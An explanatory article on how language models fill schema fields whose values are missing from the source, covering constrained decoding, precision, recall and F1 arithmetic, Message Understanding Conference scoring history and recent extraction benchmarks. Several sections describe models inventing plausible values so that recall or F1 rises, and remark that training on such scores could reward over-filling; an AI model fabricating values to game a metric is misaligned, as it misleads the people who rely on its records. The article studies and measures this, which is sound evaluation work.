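# Inflated recall in schema-based extraction: how language models fill fields whose values are missing from the source

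## What is schema-based extraction, and what should a model return when a value is missing?

In schema-based extraction, a language model reads a document and returns its contents as a fixed set of named fields. The schema is a machine-readable description of those fields, with their types and rules, and resembles the coding sheet that a human coder works from. An accounts department might use this kind of extraction on invoices, a hospital on clinical notes, and a manufacturer on warranty claims. Earlier text-mining systems needed hand-written rules or a model trained for the one task, but with a large language model, a developer describes the wanted fields in ordinary language. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, treat schema-based extraction as a measurement system. Its inputs are the document, a short prompt, a schema and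 sometimes a few worked examples, and its output is one structured record, which can become a row in a table.

The method can work very well. When four reviewers checked two models' output for 30 car recall notices against the notices themselves, 98.6% of their 720 ratings were "fully correct". But Megahed and colleagues also say that extraction is less useful in some cases, such as when a document lacks the required information. Their example is a maintenance report that records an overheated motor but gives no cause. The right entry for the root cause is "unknown", even if a failed cooling system would be a reasonable guess.

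When a value is missing from the source, the model should return whichever permitted answer means that the information is not there. It can do so only if the developer wrote the schema to allow such an answer.

### A five-field invoice

Take this short invoice:

> Harrow Street Joinery, 14 Harrow Street, Leeds, England. Invoice 2071. Issued 3 March 2026. Repair of two sash windows. Total 480.00. With thanks.

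A developer wants five fields from it and writes the following in JSON Schema, a common language for describing records in the plain-text data format JSON:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoice_number": { "type": "string" },
    "total":          { "type": "number" },
    "currency":       { "type": ["string", "null"],
                        "enum": ["GBP", "EUR", "USD", null] },
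    "due_date":       { "type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date" },
    "payment_method": { "type": "string",
                        "enum": ["bank_transfer", "card", "cash"] }
  },
  "required": ["invoice_number", "total", "currency",
               "due_date", "payment_method"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A field's **type** is the kind of data it may hold. The `total` field can hold the number 480.00 but not "480.00", which is a string.

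A **required field** is one that must appear in the output, and the `required` line lists all five. In JSON Schema itself, fields are optional unless the developer lists them on that line (Droettboom, 2023, *Understanding JSON Schema*). The commercial services are stricter. OpenAI's developer guide for Structured Outputs tells users to mark every field as required. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a similar feature, the company's Java library marks every field as required even if the developer has annotated it as optional. On such services, a model cannot signal a missing value by leaving the field out.

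It needs a **nullable field** instead, which may hold null to mean "no value". The line for `due_date` permits a string or null. Null is not the same as a missing field, as Droettboom stresses, so a null satisfies the `required` line as long as the type allows it. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes a schema for meeting notes in which an action item's owner and due date are both nullable, with descriptions that allow the model to return null if the notes do not specify one.

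An **enum** is a field whose value must come from a fixed list, as `currency` and `payment_method` do here. If an enum is nullable, its list must include null. Ajv's *JSON Schema*, part of the manual for a program that checks records against schemas, warns that making a field nullable does not add null to the list. Null is easy to leave out. For example, OpenAI's guide shows a nullable temperature unit whose enum lists only F and C, and a validator that follows the standard would reject null there.

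An **escape value** is a permitted answer that means the information is missing. Null serves as one for `currency` and `due_date`. `payment_method` has none, although the developer could add a fourth option such as `"not_stated"`. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a benchmark of fields that cannot be filled from the input, uses `insufficient_evidence` as the escape value for enums and null for strings and lists. Without an escape value, a model can still write "no quote available" in a free-text string, but it has no way to report a missing value in an enum.

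**Constrained decoding** is generation in which the software blocks every token that would break the schema. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and a model writes by picking tokens one at a time from a probability distribution.) In OpenAI's version, the software converts the schema into a grammar, works out after each token which tokens may legally follow, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. *Schema-Key Wording* gives the rule as a formula, in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026). If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, then the constrained probability is

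q(v) = p(v) / Z for every legal token, and 0 for every other,

where Z is the sum of p over the legal tokens. Suppose that at `payment_method` the unconstrained model would give 70% of its probability to null, 18% to bank transfer, 9% to card and 3% to cash (treating each as one token). Null is illegal in this field, so Z is 0.30, and the three remaining options rise to 60%, 30% and 10%. The model's preference for leaving the field empty has gone, and the finished record holds no trace of it. How real models behave under a required field is a question for experiment, but the arithmetic shows what the software does with their probabilities.

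### Stated, inferable and absent values

The invoice states its number and total. It has no currency symbol or code, but a joiner in Leeds almost certainly bills in pounds, so a reader can infer GBP. It neither states nor implies a due date or payment method, so `due_date` and `payment_method` are **absent fields**.

The line between inferable and absent is less firm than these examples suggest. A reader who infers GBP from Leeds relies on the general knowledge that English tradespeople charge in sterling. A reader could also infer a due date of 2 April from 3 March, because many invoices fall due after thirty days. Both inferences combine a fact in the document with a regularity in the world, but the regularities differ in how many exceptions they have. Somebody has to decide for each field how many exceptions are too many, since nothing on the invoice determines that.

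Published annotation rules differ on whether an inferred value is acceptable. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for updating databases of facts from new text, instructed two expert annotators to accept a fact if they could infer it "directly or indirectly" from the passage. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a model to label steps of scientific work in a series of messages. The model's prompt allows only information "explicitly present" in the messages, forbids outside knowledge, and says to leave out an uncertain item rather than guess. GBP is therefore a correct answer for the Leeds invoice under the *EMERGE* guidelines but an error under the 2026 prompt.

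A case from Usman is harder to classify. A support ticket records high priority and three earlier contacts, but the customer's call was never transcribed, and a model describes the customer as "frustrated". Usman scores this as fabrication because there is no record of what the customer said, but an annotator who accepts indirect inference could defend the answer.

Evaluators therefore need a written rule before they score anything. Without one, two annotators may write different **gold answers** (the reference values, or reference nulls, against which an output is scored), and the result will partly measure their disagreement. Deciding on the rule after reading the output is worse, because a plausible guess then looks like an inference. The model also needs the rule, in the prompt or in the field description; otherwise the test penalises it for not knowing a convention. For the invoice,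 the rule might read: infer the currency from the seller's country if no symbol or code appears; give a due date only if the invoice contains one or a payment term that determines it; give a payment method only if one appears on the invoice.

### Outcomes and measures

Comparing the model's output with the gold answers puts each field into one of five categories. The examples in the table follow the rule above and assume that the developer has added `"not_stated"` to the payment methods.

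| Gold answer | Model returns | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | Correct value (C) | `total`: 480.00 |
| A value | A different value | Wrong value (W) | `total`: 48.00 |
| A value | An escape value, or no field | Omission (O) | `currency`: null |
| Null | An escape value | Correct null (N) | `due_date`: null |
| Null | A value | Value where null was right (F) | `due_date`: 2026-04-02 |

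**Abstention** means returning an escape value or leaving a field out. It is correct when the field's value is missing from the source, but counts as an omission when the source contains the value.

The last row covers two different mistakes. The date 2 April 2026 is a **fabricated value** because it does not appear on the invoice and nothing there supports it. If the model had returned 3 March 2026, the date of issue, that would have been a **wrong-context value**, meaning a real value from the invoice copied into the wrong field. Wrong-context values can also occur when the gold answer is a value, for instance if an invoice lists a deposit and the model returns it as the total.

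The categories are older than language models. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor and Sundheim, 1993) set out nearly the same list for the fifth Message Understanding Conference, which evaluated systems that filled templates from text. It called a value "spurious" if the slot should have been blank, called a correct blank "noncommittal", and had another category for near matches. Benchmarks still differ on how to score correct blanks. Chinchor and Sundheim left them out of their metrics, while *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, gives credit for them.

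If correct nulls earn no credit, three measures follow from the counts:

- **Precision**, the share of returned values that are correct: C / (C + W + F)
- **Recall**, the share of gold values that the system returned correctly: C / (C + W + O)
- **Fabrication rate**, the share of absent fields that the system fills with a value: F / (F + N)

Despite its name, the fabrication rate counts copied values along with invented ones, because it registers only that a value stands where null belongs.

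Suppose a model returns the invoice number, the total, GBP, 2 April and bank transfer. Three values are correct and two fill absent fields, so precision is 3/5, recall is 3/3 and the fabrication rate is 2/2. The two invented values don't affect recall because its formula doesn't include F. A more careful model that returns the same three correct values and abstains on the other two fields scores 3/3 for precision, 3/3 for recall and 0/2 for fabrication. If the evaluator then switches to a rule that accepts only stated values, the gold answer for `currency` becomes null. The careful model's precision falls to 2/3 and its fabrication rate rises to 1/3, even though its output is the same. Readers therefore need to know which rule the evaluator used to interpret these scores.

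The fabrication rate also differs from overgeneration, a similar but older measure. Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* defined overgeneration in 1991 as spurious values divided by all the values a system returned. It was intended to deter developers from over-filling templates to raise their scores. In the 1993 paper, two hypothetical systems each fill 10 of the 45 slots that the answer key leaves blank, so both have a fabrication rate of 22%. System A returns 55 values and system B returns 35, so overgeneration is 18% for A and 29% for B. Although both are equally prone to fill a blank, B has higher overgeneration because it returned fewer values for the slots that did have answers.

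### Why a fabricated value is hard to notice

The accounts department's software accepts the invented due date. The record parses because it is well-formed JSON, and it passes validation because "2026-04-02" is a string in date format. It would also pass a check that due dates fall after issue dates, and a clerk who glanced at it would see an ordinary thirty-day term. A null would have shown up as an empty cell, and somebody could have phoned the joiner to ask for the date.

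None of these checks compares the record with the invoice. Droettboom notes that a schema describes only the structure of data, and that checking its meaning usually requires a separate program. The vendors' guarantees have the same limit. Anthropic promises valid JSON, correct types and all required fields, and OpenAI cautioned when it launched its feature that the values inside a valid record could still be wrong.

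Experiments support this for errors in general. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Constraints raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five, but most of the models still made content errors. One model, asked to write an email, produced a complete, valid function call whose message body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It received full marks because the scoring checked only that the field was present. The gap between valid and correct output can be far wider with larger models and real documents. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a separate benchmark from the one of the same name above, found that for one type of document 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed on content. Those failures include omissions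 and misread values as well as fabricated ones, so the figure doesn't give a rate of fabrication. Ferguson and colleagues do separate the risks of omission and fabrication in principle, since an omission loses true information, while a fabricated value may put false information into the next system.

Checking values against outside facts does not show whether the source supports them either. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) examines models that label texts about named entities, and finds that the models fill in labels from memory where the text contains no evidence. Many of these labels are true and pass a test of accuracy, because they match external databases and agree with human coders who were free to use their own knowledge. But a dataset meant to record what the texts state then contains facts they do not state, and sparse documents look more informative than they are. In the invoice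 example, the joiner might in fact take payment by bank transfer, and the supplier's file might confirm it. The value "bank transfer" would still lack **grounding**, a tie to the passage of the source that supports it, and the only way to find out would be to look for that passage in the invoice.

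## How can guessing raise recall while precision falls?

On the five-field invoice, guessing lowered the model's precision and left its recall unchanged. In a larger test, some guesses are right, which raises recall. In an invented test of 1,000 fields, 600 have a value in the source and 400 are absent. System A abstains when it finds nothing. It returns 550 values: 520 are correct, 20 are wrong values for fields that have an answer, and 10 fill absent fields. System B fills all 1,000 fields and gets 560 right.

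| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values (C) | 520 | 560 |
| Wrong values (W) | 20 | 40 |
| Omissions (O) | 60 | 0 |
| Correct nulls (N) | 390 | 0 |
| Values where null was right (F) | 10 | 400 |
| Precision | 520/550 = 94.5% | 560/1,000 = 56.0% |
| Recall | 520/600 = 86.7% | 560/600 = 93.3% |
| F1 | 90.4% | 70.0% |
| Fabrication rate | 10/400 = 2.5% | 400/400 = 100% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and evaluators often use it as a single overall score. If a system returns M values, C of them correct, and there are G gold values, then precision is C/M, recall is C/G, and F1 is 2C/(M + G).

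B has higher recall because it found 40 values that A missed, so anyone who reads only the recall row will prefer it. If B is A with a guess in each of the 450 fields that A left empty, then 60 of those guesses filled omissions, and 40 of them were right. The other 390 replaced correct nulls, so they were all wrong. B therefore gained 40 correct values and 410 wrong ones, which means only 8.9% of its guesses were right. The right and wrong guesses look the same in its output.

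### When a guess improves the score

Replacing a null with a guess can never lower recall. The answer key fixes G, so recall changes only if C does. If the source contains the value, the null was an omission, so a correct guess adds one to C and a wrong guess leaves C unchanged. If the value is absent, the guess turns a correct null into an error that recall does not count. A developer who cared only about recall would therefore have the model fill every field. In *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993) note that a system making yes-or-no decisions gets perfect recall by never deciding "no" and perfect precision by never deciding "yes". They concluded that an evaluation needs recall and at least one other measure.

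A guess lowers precision on average if it is less likely to be right than the values the system already returns. If p is the chance that the guess is right, expected precision after the guess is (C + p)/(M + 1), which is lower than C/M whenever p is lower than C/M. System A's precision is 94.5%, so even a guess with a 90% chance of being right would lower it on average.

The condition for F1 is much easier to meet. One more guess raises expected F1 if

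2(C + p) / (M + 1 + G) > 2C / (M + G).

Cancelling the 2s and multiplying out gives

(C + p)(M + G) > C(M + G + 1),

and subtracting C(M + G) from both sides leaves

p(M + G) > C, or p > C / (M + G).

The right-hand side is half the current F1, so a guess raises F1, on average, when its chance of being right exceeds that value. For System A, that value is 520/1,150, or 45.2%. A guess whose chance of being right is between 45.2% and 94.5% raises recall and F1, on average, while lowering precision.

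The same rule applies to a batch of guesses, with p as the share that are right. Only 8.9% of B's 450 guesses were right, far below the 45.2% needed to raise F1, so F1 fell from 90.4% to 70%. If the system had known which 60 blanks were omissions and guessed only at those, two-thirds of its guesses would have been right. Precision would have fallen to 91.8%, but F1 would have risen to 92.6%.

In extraction, p is the chance that the source contains a value multiplied by the chance that the guess matches it if it does. The source contained a value for only 13.3% of A's blanks, so even perfect guesses would have been right at most 13.3% of the time. Filling every blank was therefore bound to lower F1.

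A system with an F1 of 40% gains from any guess that has more than a 20% chance of being right. This cutoff is half the system's F1, so F1 most encourages guessing in the systems that read worst. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) pointed out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the cutoff can never exceed one half, since F1 cannot exceed 100%.

Lipton and colleagues proved a related result for classifiers whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that labels rated at 30% are correct 30% of the time. For these classifiers, the probability cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. If a classifier accepts labels one by one, starting with the most probable, F1 rises as long as the next label's probability is above half the F1 reached so far, and it peaks when the two are equal. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same cutoff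 by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

A classifier therefore can't decide whether to predict a label from that label's probability alone. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a label with a probability of 0.1 is worth predicting if it is the most probable in its batch. In a large batch where every other label has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about two-thirds and the cutoff is about one-third, so the classifier should drop the 0.1 label.

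A classifier that has no information, and so gives every example the same probability, maximises its expected F1 by predicting the label for every example. Suppose a field reads "yes" on 10 forms out of 100 and is absent from the other 90. A system that cannot read the forms gets an F1 of zero if it returns nothing. If it writes "yes" on 50 forms at random, its expected F1 is 16.7%. Writing "yes" on all 100 raises F1 to 18.2%, but it also fills the field on all 90 forms where it is absent, a fabrication rate of 100%.

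A field that is nearly always empty hardly affects a total over all fields, but some evaluators compute F1 for each field and average the results, a method known as macro F1. That field then counts as much as one that is nearly always full. Lipton and colleagues examined the effect on 26,853 subject labels for biomedical articles. They found that if a classifier loses the features that identify the rare labels, the threshold that maximises macro F1 makes it predict those labels frequently, a behaviour they called "far from desirable".

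An evaluator can move the cutoff by weighting recall and precision differently. Chinchor and Sundheim give the general formula, where P is precision, R is recall and β is the importance of recall relative to precision:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R).

The steps used for F1 then give a cutoff of C/(M + β²G). If recall matters twice as much as precision (β = 2), System A gains from any guess with more than a 17.6% chance of being right. If recall matters half as much (β = 0.5), a guess needs more than a 74.3% chance. The choice of β therefore determines how much guessing the evaluator tolerates.

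### Four sources of inflated recall

Recall is inflated when it overstates how many values a system read from the source. This can happen in at least four ways, which don't all affect precision in the same way.

Guessing can raise recall when a field's value is predictable. Suppose 60 of 100 invoices state a currency, and 57 of those are in pounds. A system that writes GBP on every invoice without reading any has 95% recall for that field and 57% precision. If all 100 invoices had stated a currency, in the same proportions, both measures would have been 95%, and the scores would not have shown that the system was guessing. Guessing a predictable value lowers precision only when the source omits the value or states an unusual one.

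In MUC-3, the third Message Understanding Conference, systems extracted details of terrorist incidents from news reports. Chinchor and colleagues found that many of the reports described the same attack, so the word "Jesuits" was a very good statistical predictor of the incident type "murder". A system could therefore give the right answer, which was in the text, without working out who had done what to whom. The researchers warned that recall and precision might both be higher in the test than in real use. It is also hard to tell whether an individual value is correct by luck. Sundheim's *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* describes values that resembled the gold answer but came from a remote part of the article. Scorers had to check the context to decide whether such a value was "fortuitously correct".

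**Gold answers from fuller records.** An evaluator may take the gold answers from a database instead of the documents the model saw. Suppose a company's ledger has values for 100 of the 400 absent fields in the invented test, perhaps because a clerk settled the due dates by phone. The key now holds 700 values. If B's guesses match 80 of the extra 100, its recall is 640/700, or 91.4%, and its precision rises from 56% to 64%. If A's ten values on absent fields are all still wrong, its recall drops from 86.7% to 74.3%, because the key now counts many of its correct nulls as omissions. B's lead in recall grows from 7 points to 17, although neither system has changed its output. A model that supplies labels from memory benefits in the same way when an evaluator checks them against outside databases, as in *When the Text Is Silent*.

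Scoring only the fields that have a gold value leaves recall unchanged but excludes the values a system invented for absent fields, which are needed to interpret that recall. If the evaluator drops the 400 absent fields from the test, B's precision rises from 56% to 560/600, or 93.3%, and A's from 94.5% to 520/540, or 96.3%. B's F1 is now 93.3% and A's is 91.2%, which reverses their F1 ranking. The fabrication rate can no longer be calculated because its denominator is the number of absent fields. Such a test can still measure how well a system reads the values that exist, but its precision should not be taken as the precision for whole documents.

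A model can also inflate recall on lists, because it can return any number of items. If a report describes five defects and the model lists 25, including the right five, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) defines recall as the overlap between the predicted and reference sets divided by the size of the reference set, and precision as the same overlap divided by the size of the predicted set. Adding items to the list can't reduce the overlap, so it can't reduce recall.

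Precision should fall when a model pads its output, but whether it does depends on how the scorer matches predicted items to reference items. Chen and colleagues distinguish one-to-one matching from rules that let several predicted items match the same reference item. Under the looser rules, five wordings of a single defect could all count as correct, and precision would be too high.

### How the Message Understanding Conferences dealt with over-filling

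Evaluators faced these problems long before language models. MUC-3, held in May 1991, tested 15 systems on 100 unseen news items about Latin America. Each system had to produce an 18-slot template for every relevant terrorist incident, and 35 of the items required no filled template. Scorers sorted the slots into much the same categories as in MUC-5: correct (C), incorrect (W), missing (O), spurious (F), noncommittal (N) and partial, which earned half a point.

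The organisers added overgeneration, or F / (C + W + F), to the measures they took from information retrieval. In the invented test, overgeneration is 10/550, or 1.8%, for System A and 400/1,000, or 40%, for System B.

A spurious value could still come from the source text. In a sample message that Chinchor and colleagues reprint, attackers throw dynamite at a police station in Medellín. The task rules excluded attacks on the police, so a template for this incident would have been spurious even if every value in it came from the report. High overgeneration in these tests therefore reflects poor judgement of relevance as well as invented values.

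MUC-3 measured overgeneration, but its official scoring method, Matched/Missing, barely penalised it. If a system overlooked an incident, every slot of the missing template counted against it. If a system produced a template for an incident that was not in the key, only the template's ID slot counted against it. A spurious template with ten filled slots, including the ID, therefore counted as one spurious value instead of ten. Chinchor acknowledged that this method penalised over-filling the database less than under-filling it. For the official test, the organisers also calculated a stricter score called All Templates, which counted every slot in both cases, but they used it only for analysis.

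The scoring program's second weakness was that it paired each system's templates with those in the key in whatever way gave the best score, however poor the fit, so a template about one incident could earn points for details that happened to match the key's template for a different incident. Sundheim, who chaired the programme committee for the next conference, wrote that the MUC-3 measures had implicitly encouraged developers to seek "high recall at the expense of high overgeneration".

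MUC-4 followed in 1992 with several changes:

- All Templates became the main scoring method.
- The program paired two templates only if their contents met a minimum standard of agreement. Otherwise the system had one spurious template and one missing template.
- A new method, Matched/Spurious, gave a further view of the penalties for missing and spurious data.
- The F-measure provided a single score for ranking systems. With equal weights, a system with 50% recall and 50% precision scores 50%, and one with 30% and 70% scores 42%. In MUC-3 there had been no principled way to rank the two.

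Sundheim then compared the 11 systems that took part in both years, after converting the old test to the new format. Average recall rose by 8 points. Under the old Matched/Missing method, precision rose by 2 points and overgeneration rose by 2. Under All Templates, precision rose by 11 points and overgeneration fell by 12. She attributed the difference to the new scoring, which seemed to have made developers concentrate on the problem of over-filling.

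The developers also had another year to work on their systems, and the two years used different test messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. But the extra work doesn't obviously explain why the gains were so much larger under All Templates, the measure that now counted. Nine of the 11 systems improved more under All Templates than under Matched/Missing, and eight of those nine also raised their recall, so most developers did not improve by sacrificing recall. A model could face the same incentive if its training rewarded the score.

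Over-filling was still severe. On one of the two MUC-4 test sets, the 17 systems averaged 31% recall, 34% precision and 55% overgeneration.

For MUC-5, in 1993, the organisers demoted recall, precision and the F-measure to unofficial status and adopted an error rate. Without partial matches, it is

error per response fill = (W + O + F) / (C + W + O + F).

Recall and precision don't isolate wrong values. A wrong value lowers both, as if the system had missed one answer and separately made up another. Chinchor and Sundheim thought this described many errors fairly but others poorly, especially near matches. This was one reason they added a measure called substitution. It is the share of wrong values among the slots where both the system and the answer key gave a value, with partial matches counted as half wrong.

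The new error rate needed such accompanying measures because it doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. Chinchor and Sundheim's two hypothetical systems have overgeneration of 18% and 29%, but both have an error of 73%, as does a third system with no spurious values. In the actual MUC-5 results, the error rate and the F-measure ranked the systems in the same order.

The organisers gave no credit for correct blanks because the score couldn't show whether a system knew that there was no answer or had failed to find one. Immature systems more often left too much blank than too little. If correct blanks had counted, all 17 MUC-4 systems would have changed rank on one of the test sets. In the 1,000-field example, a program that returns null for everything gets 400 fields right, or 40%, without reading a document. But giving no credit for correct blanks also means that System A gets nothing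 for its 390 correct nulls, and those are the fields where A differs most from B.

Makhoul, Kubala and colleagues (2000), in *Performance Measures For Information Extraction*, objected that these scores were still too lenient towards some errors. They rewrote the shortfall from a perfect F1 as

1 − F1 = (W + (O + F)/2) / (C + W + (O + F)/2).

In this form, an omission or a value given for an absent field counts half as much as a wrong value. They saw no reason to count these errors less and thought that doing so made systems look much better than they were. Someone who regards a wrong value as two mistakes could defend the ratio, though, because every mistake then carries the same weight.

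Their criticism of the MUC-5 error rate bears more directly on absent fields. F appears in its denominator as well as its numerator, so each further spurious value adds less to the error than the last. Makhoul and colleagues compare a system that returns nothing with one that misses every answer and also adds spurious values equal to 20% of the gold total. The MUC-5 rate is 100% for both. They proposed dividing by the number of gold values instead, which gives 100% and 120%, and called the result the slot error rate. The choice makes a large difference to System B:

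| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall from perfect F1 | 1 − F1 | 9.6% | 30.0% |
| Error per response fill | (W + O + F) / (C + W + O + F) | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Slot error rate | (W + O + F) / (C + W + O) | 15.0% | 73.3% |

Some guessing can improve even the slot error rate. A correct guess removes an omission, a guess at an absent field adds an error, and a wrong guess at a field that does have a value leaves the number of errors unchanged. Guessing therefore lowers the slot error rate, on average, when a guess is more likely to be right than to fill an absent field. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right, a 60% chance of being wrong when the document does contain the value, and a 10% chance of filling an absent field. For System A, that guess would improve the slot error rate but lower F1.

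## How do benchmarks score a field that should be empty?

The MUC organisers gave no credit for a correct blank, and people who evaluate language models still disagree about whether to give any. Two benchmarks, both called *ExtractBench*, take different approaches. Ferguson and colleagues released one in February 2026, and Boyang Zhang and colleagues released the other in July 2026. Zhang's team works at LlamaIndex, which sells three of the fourteen systems in the July test. The most expensive of those three came first for both accuracy and grounding.

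### Telling omission from hallucination

Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between fields that hold a value, fields that hold null and fields that are missing from the output. They count a missing field as an omission if the answer key has a value for it, and a value as a hallucination if the key has null. Like the fabrication rate, the hallucination category includes wrong-context values as well as fabricated ones.

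An evaluator could use these categories to calculate a fabrication rate, but the paper's main results don't include one. They give the share of outputs that are valid JSON and the share of fields that pass. Six models each processed 35 documents, and 107 of the 210 outputs were valid, but only 4.6% of fields passed. Seven of the documents are company financial filings with a 369-field schema, and no model produced valid output for any of them. These filings account for 84% of the field checks, and every field in an invalid output fails, whether or not the filing contains a value for it. In the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, though those outputs tended to come from the easier documents. Neither percentage measures how often the models filled a field that should have been null.

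### One score for both kinds of error

Zhang and colleagues count a field as null if the model leaves it out. Each single-value field adds one to the denominators of both precision and recall. It adds one to both numerators only if the output matches the answer key, including when both are null. The table compares this with the usual rule, which gives no credit for correct nulls.

| Answer key | Model returns | Usual rule | July rule, single-value field | July rule, whole record in a list |
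|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value | A different value | Lowers both | Lowers both | Lowers both |
| A value | Nothing | Lowers recall | Lowers both | Lowers recall |
| Nothing | Nothing | No effect | Raises both | No effect |
| Nothing | A value | Lowers precision | Lowers both | Lowers precision |

For single-value fields, precision and recall are therefore always equal. Both are the share of fields that match the key:

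precision = recall = (C + N) / (C + W + O + N + F).

In the 1,000-field example, the two rules give these results for System A, for System B and for a program that returns null in every field:

| | System A | System B | All nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, usual rule | 94.5% | 56.0% | undefined |
| Recall, usual rule | 86.7% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Precision and recall, July rule | 91.0% | 56.0% | 40.0% |

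System B still fills all 400 absent fields, but its recall is no longer high because those fields now count in the denominator. Someone who looks only at recall will now prefer System A.

However, the July rule's single figure can't distinguish over-filling from excessive caution. A system that returned 160 correct values and left the other 840 fields null would also score 56% under it. Under the usual rule, that system would have 100% precision and 26.7% recall, almost the reverse of System B's scores.

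The same thing happens with one of the benchmark's documents, a statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurer, that lists approved and denied claims. Zhang and colleagues print 12 of its 45 fields, two of which should be null. Claude Code, an agent that can run its own scripts on a document, left those two null but omitted two dollar amounts. Datalab, a commercial extraction service, found all ten values but also filled the two null fields, copying the status of the whole claim into a field for the status of one line. Under the July rule, each gets 10 of the 12 fields right. Under the usual rule, Claude Code has 100% precision and 80% recall, and Datalab has 83.3% precision and 100% recall.

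The July rule still rewards some guessing. It counts the same errors as the slot error rate, so under either measure a guess improves the score, on average, if it is more likely to be right than to fill an absent field.

Absent fields also make a high score easier to get. Suppose a longer schema adds 2,000 absent fields to the test and System A fills 2.5% of them, as before. Its score rises from 91.0% to 95.3%, and the all-null program's score doubles to 80%. In the July benchmark, the schemas for Form 1040, the US income tax return, have more than 1,300 fields, including some for optional schedules that the taxpayer may not have filed.

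According to Zhang and colleagues, the characteristic failure on dense forms is inventing values for blank fields. They don't publish a separate rate for this failure, and the overall scores on dense forms are a poor substitute because a document scores zero if the system returns no output for it. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, so its score of 80.5% on dense forms reflects both rejected schemas and reading mistakes.

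### Long lists

Scoring for lists follows the usual rule more closely. The scoring program pairs predicted records with gold records to minimize mismatches, using each record in at most one pair. A missing record then lowers only recall, and an extra record lowers only precision. A system that pads its lists can therefore have high recall but low precision.

On long documents, the benchmark found the opposite pattern:

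| System | Precision / recall, up to 10 pages | Precision / recall, over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.2% / 87.7% | 83.7% / 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% / 78.2% | 71.2% / 33.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96.0% / 95.5% | 94.0% / 78.6% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% / 96.5% | 94.3% / 94.5% |

Gemini's values on long documents were mostly correct, but it left out most of the records. Zhang and colleagues say that context limits keep most systems from working through a long document in one pass, and that those with no method for continuing stop early. The longest list has 26,725 rows. On tables of more than a thousand rows, all six models that produced their answer in a single pass had an F1 below 10%. The drops of 45 and 61 points in recall are too large to dismiss, even though the long-document figures come from only 20 documents.

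Recall exceeded precision by at most 3.5 points for any system at any document length, so the averages show little sign that systems added extra items to lists. The averages can't show whether systems filled single-value fields that should have been empty, because an error in such a field lowers precision and recall equally.

### Grounding scores leave out blank fields

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a system could point to the source of each value. At page level, a field counts as grounded if the value is correct and the system cites the right page. At word level, the system must also draw a box around the words. The overlap between its box and the gold box must be at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

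The best system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, had a grounding F1 of 84.9% at page level and 46.4% at word level. Reducto, another commercial service, had 71.7% and 43.3%, while Datalab had 48.5% and 2.0%. The eight general models and coding agents scored zero because they don't return citations by default. The documents may still have supported their values, but a reviewer would have to search for the evidence.

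The word-level test is strict because the gold box fits tightly around the words. If a system outlines a whole table cell three times that size, the overlap is only one-third and the field fails, even though a person checking the value would still find it at once. The 38.5-point gap between the best system's two scores may therefore be due to loose boxes as well as boxes in the wrong place. On the scanned forms, an extraction system proposed each box and a human annotator accepted, changed or deleted it. If that system resembled one of those in the test, the accepted boxes would have favoured the tested system.

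A blank field has no words to put a box around, so it doesn't affect the grounding scores. Grounding precision counts only citations for fields that have a gold box, and grounding recall counts only the fields with such a box. If a system invents a payment method and cites the line "With thanks" as evidence, only its accuracy score falls. High grounding scores therefore show that a system can locate values in the source, but not whether it also cites false evidence for values it invents.

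### Tests in which every answer exists

Two other benchmarks measure how often valid records contain correct values, but neither tests absent fields.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on 5,324 records. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings, and the models received all of them as text. The paper states that the answer is "already present in the provided context", and none of its seven measures gives a fabrication rate. In April 2026 the best results for each type of source were:

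| Source | Best model | Outputs that fit the schema | Gold values matched exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% |
| Scanned documents | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.4's output fit the schema for 99.97% of the Wikipedia records, but only 48.6% of the records were completely correct. Some errors are just differences in wording. The scoring requires an exact match, so "First of December" counts as wrong if the answer key has "December 1st". A more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words raises Gemini's score on meetings from 23.7% to 46.4%. Other errors are factual. For example, one model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the meeting had settled on 15 to 35.

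The main measure, Value Accuracy, is the fraction of gold values that the output matches. This resembles recall, but Singh and colleagues add a penalty for extra material. They compare the set of fields and list items in the output with the set in the answer key, and on Wikipedia records they give the whole record a zero if the F1 between the two sets is below 95%. In a Wikipedia record with four gold values, one extra value lowers the F1 to 88.9%, so the record scores zero.

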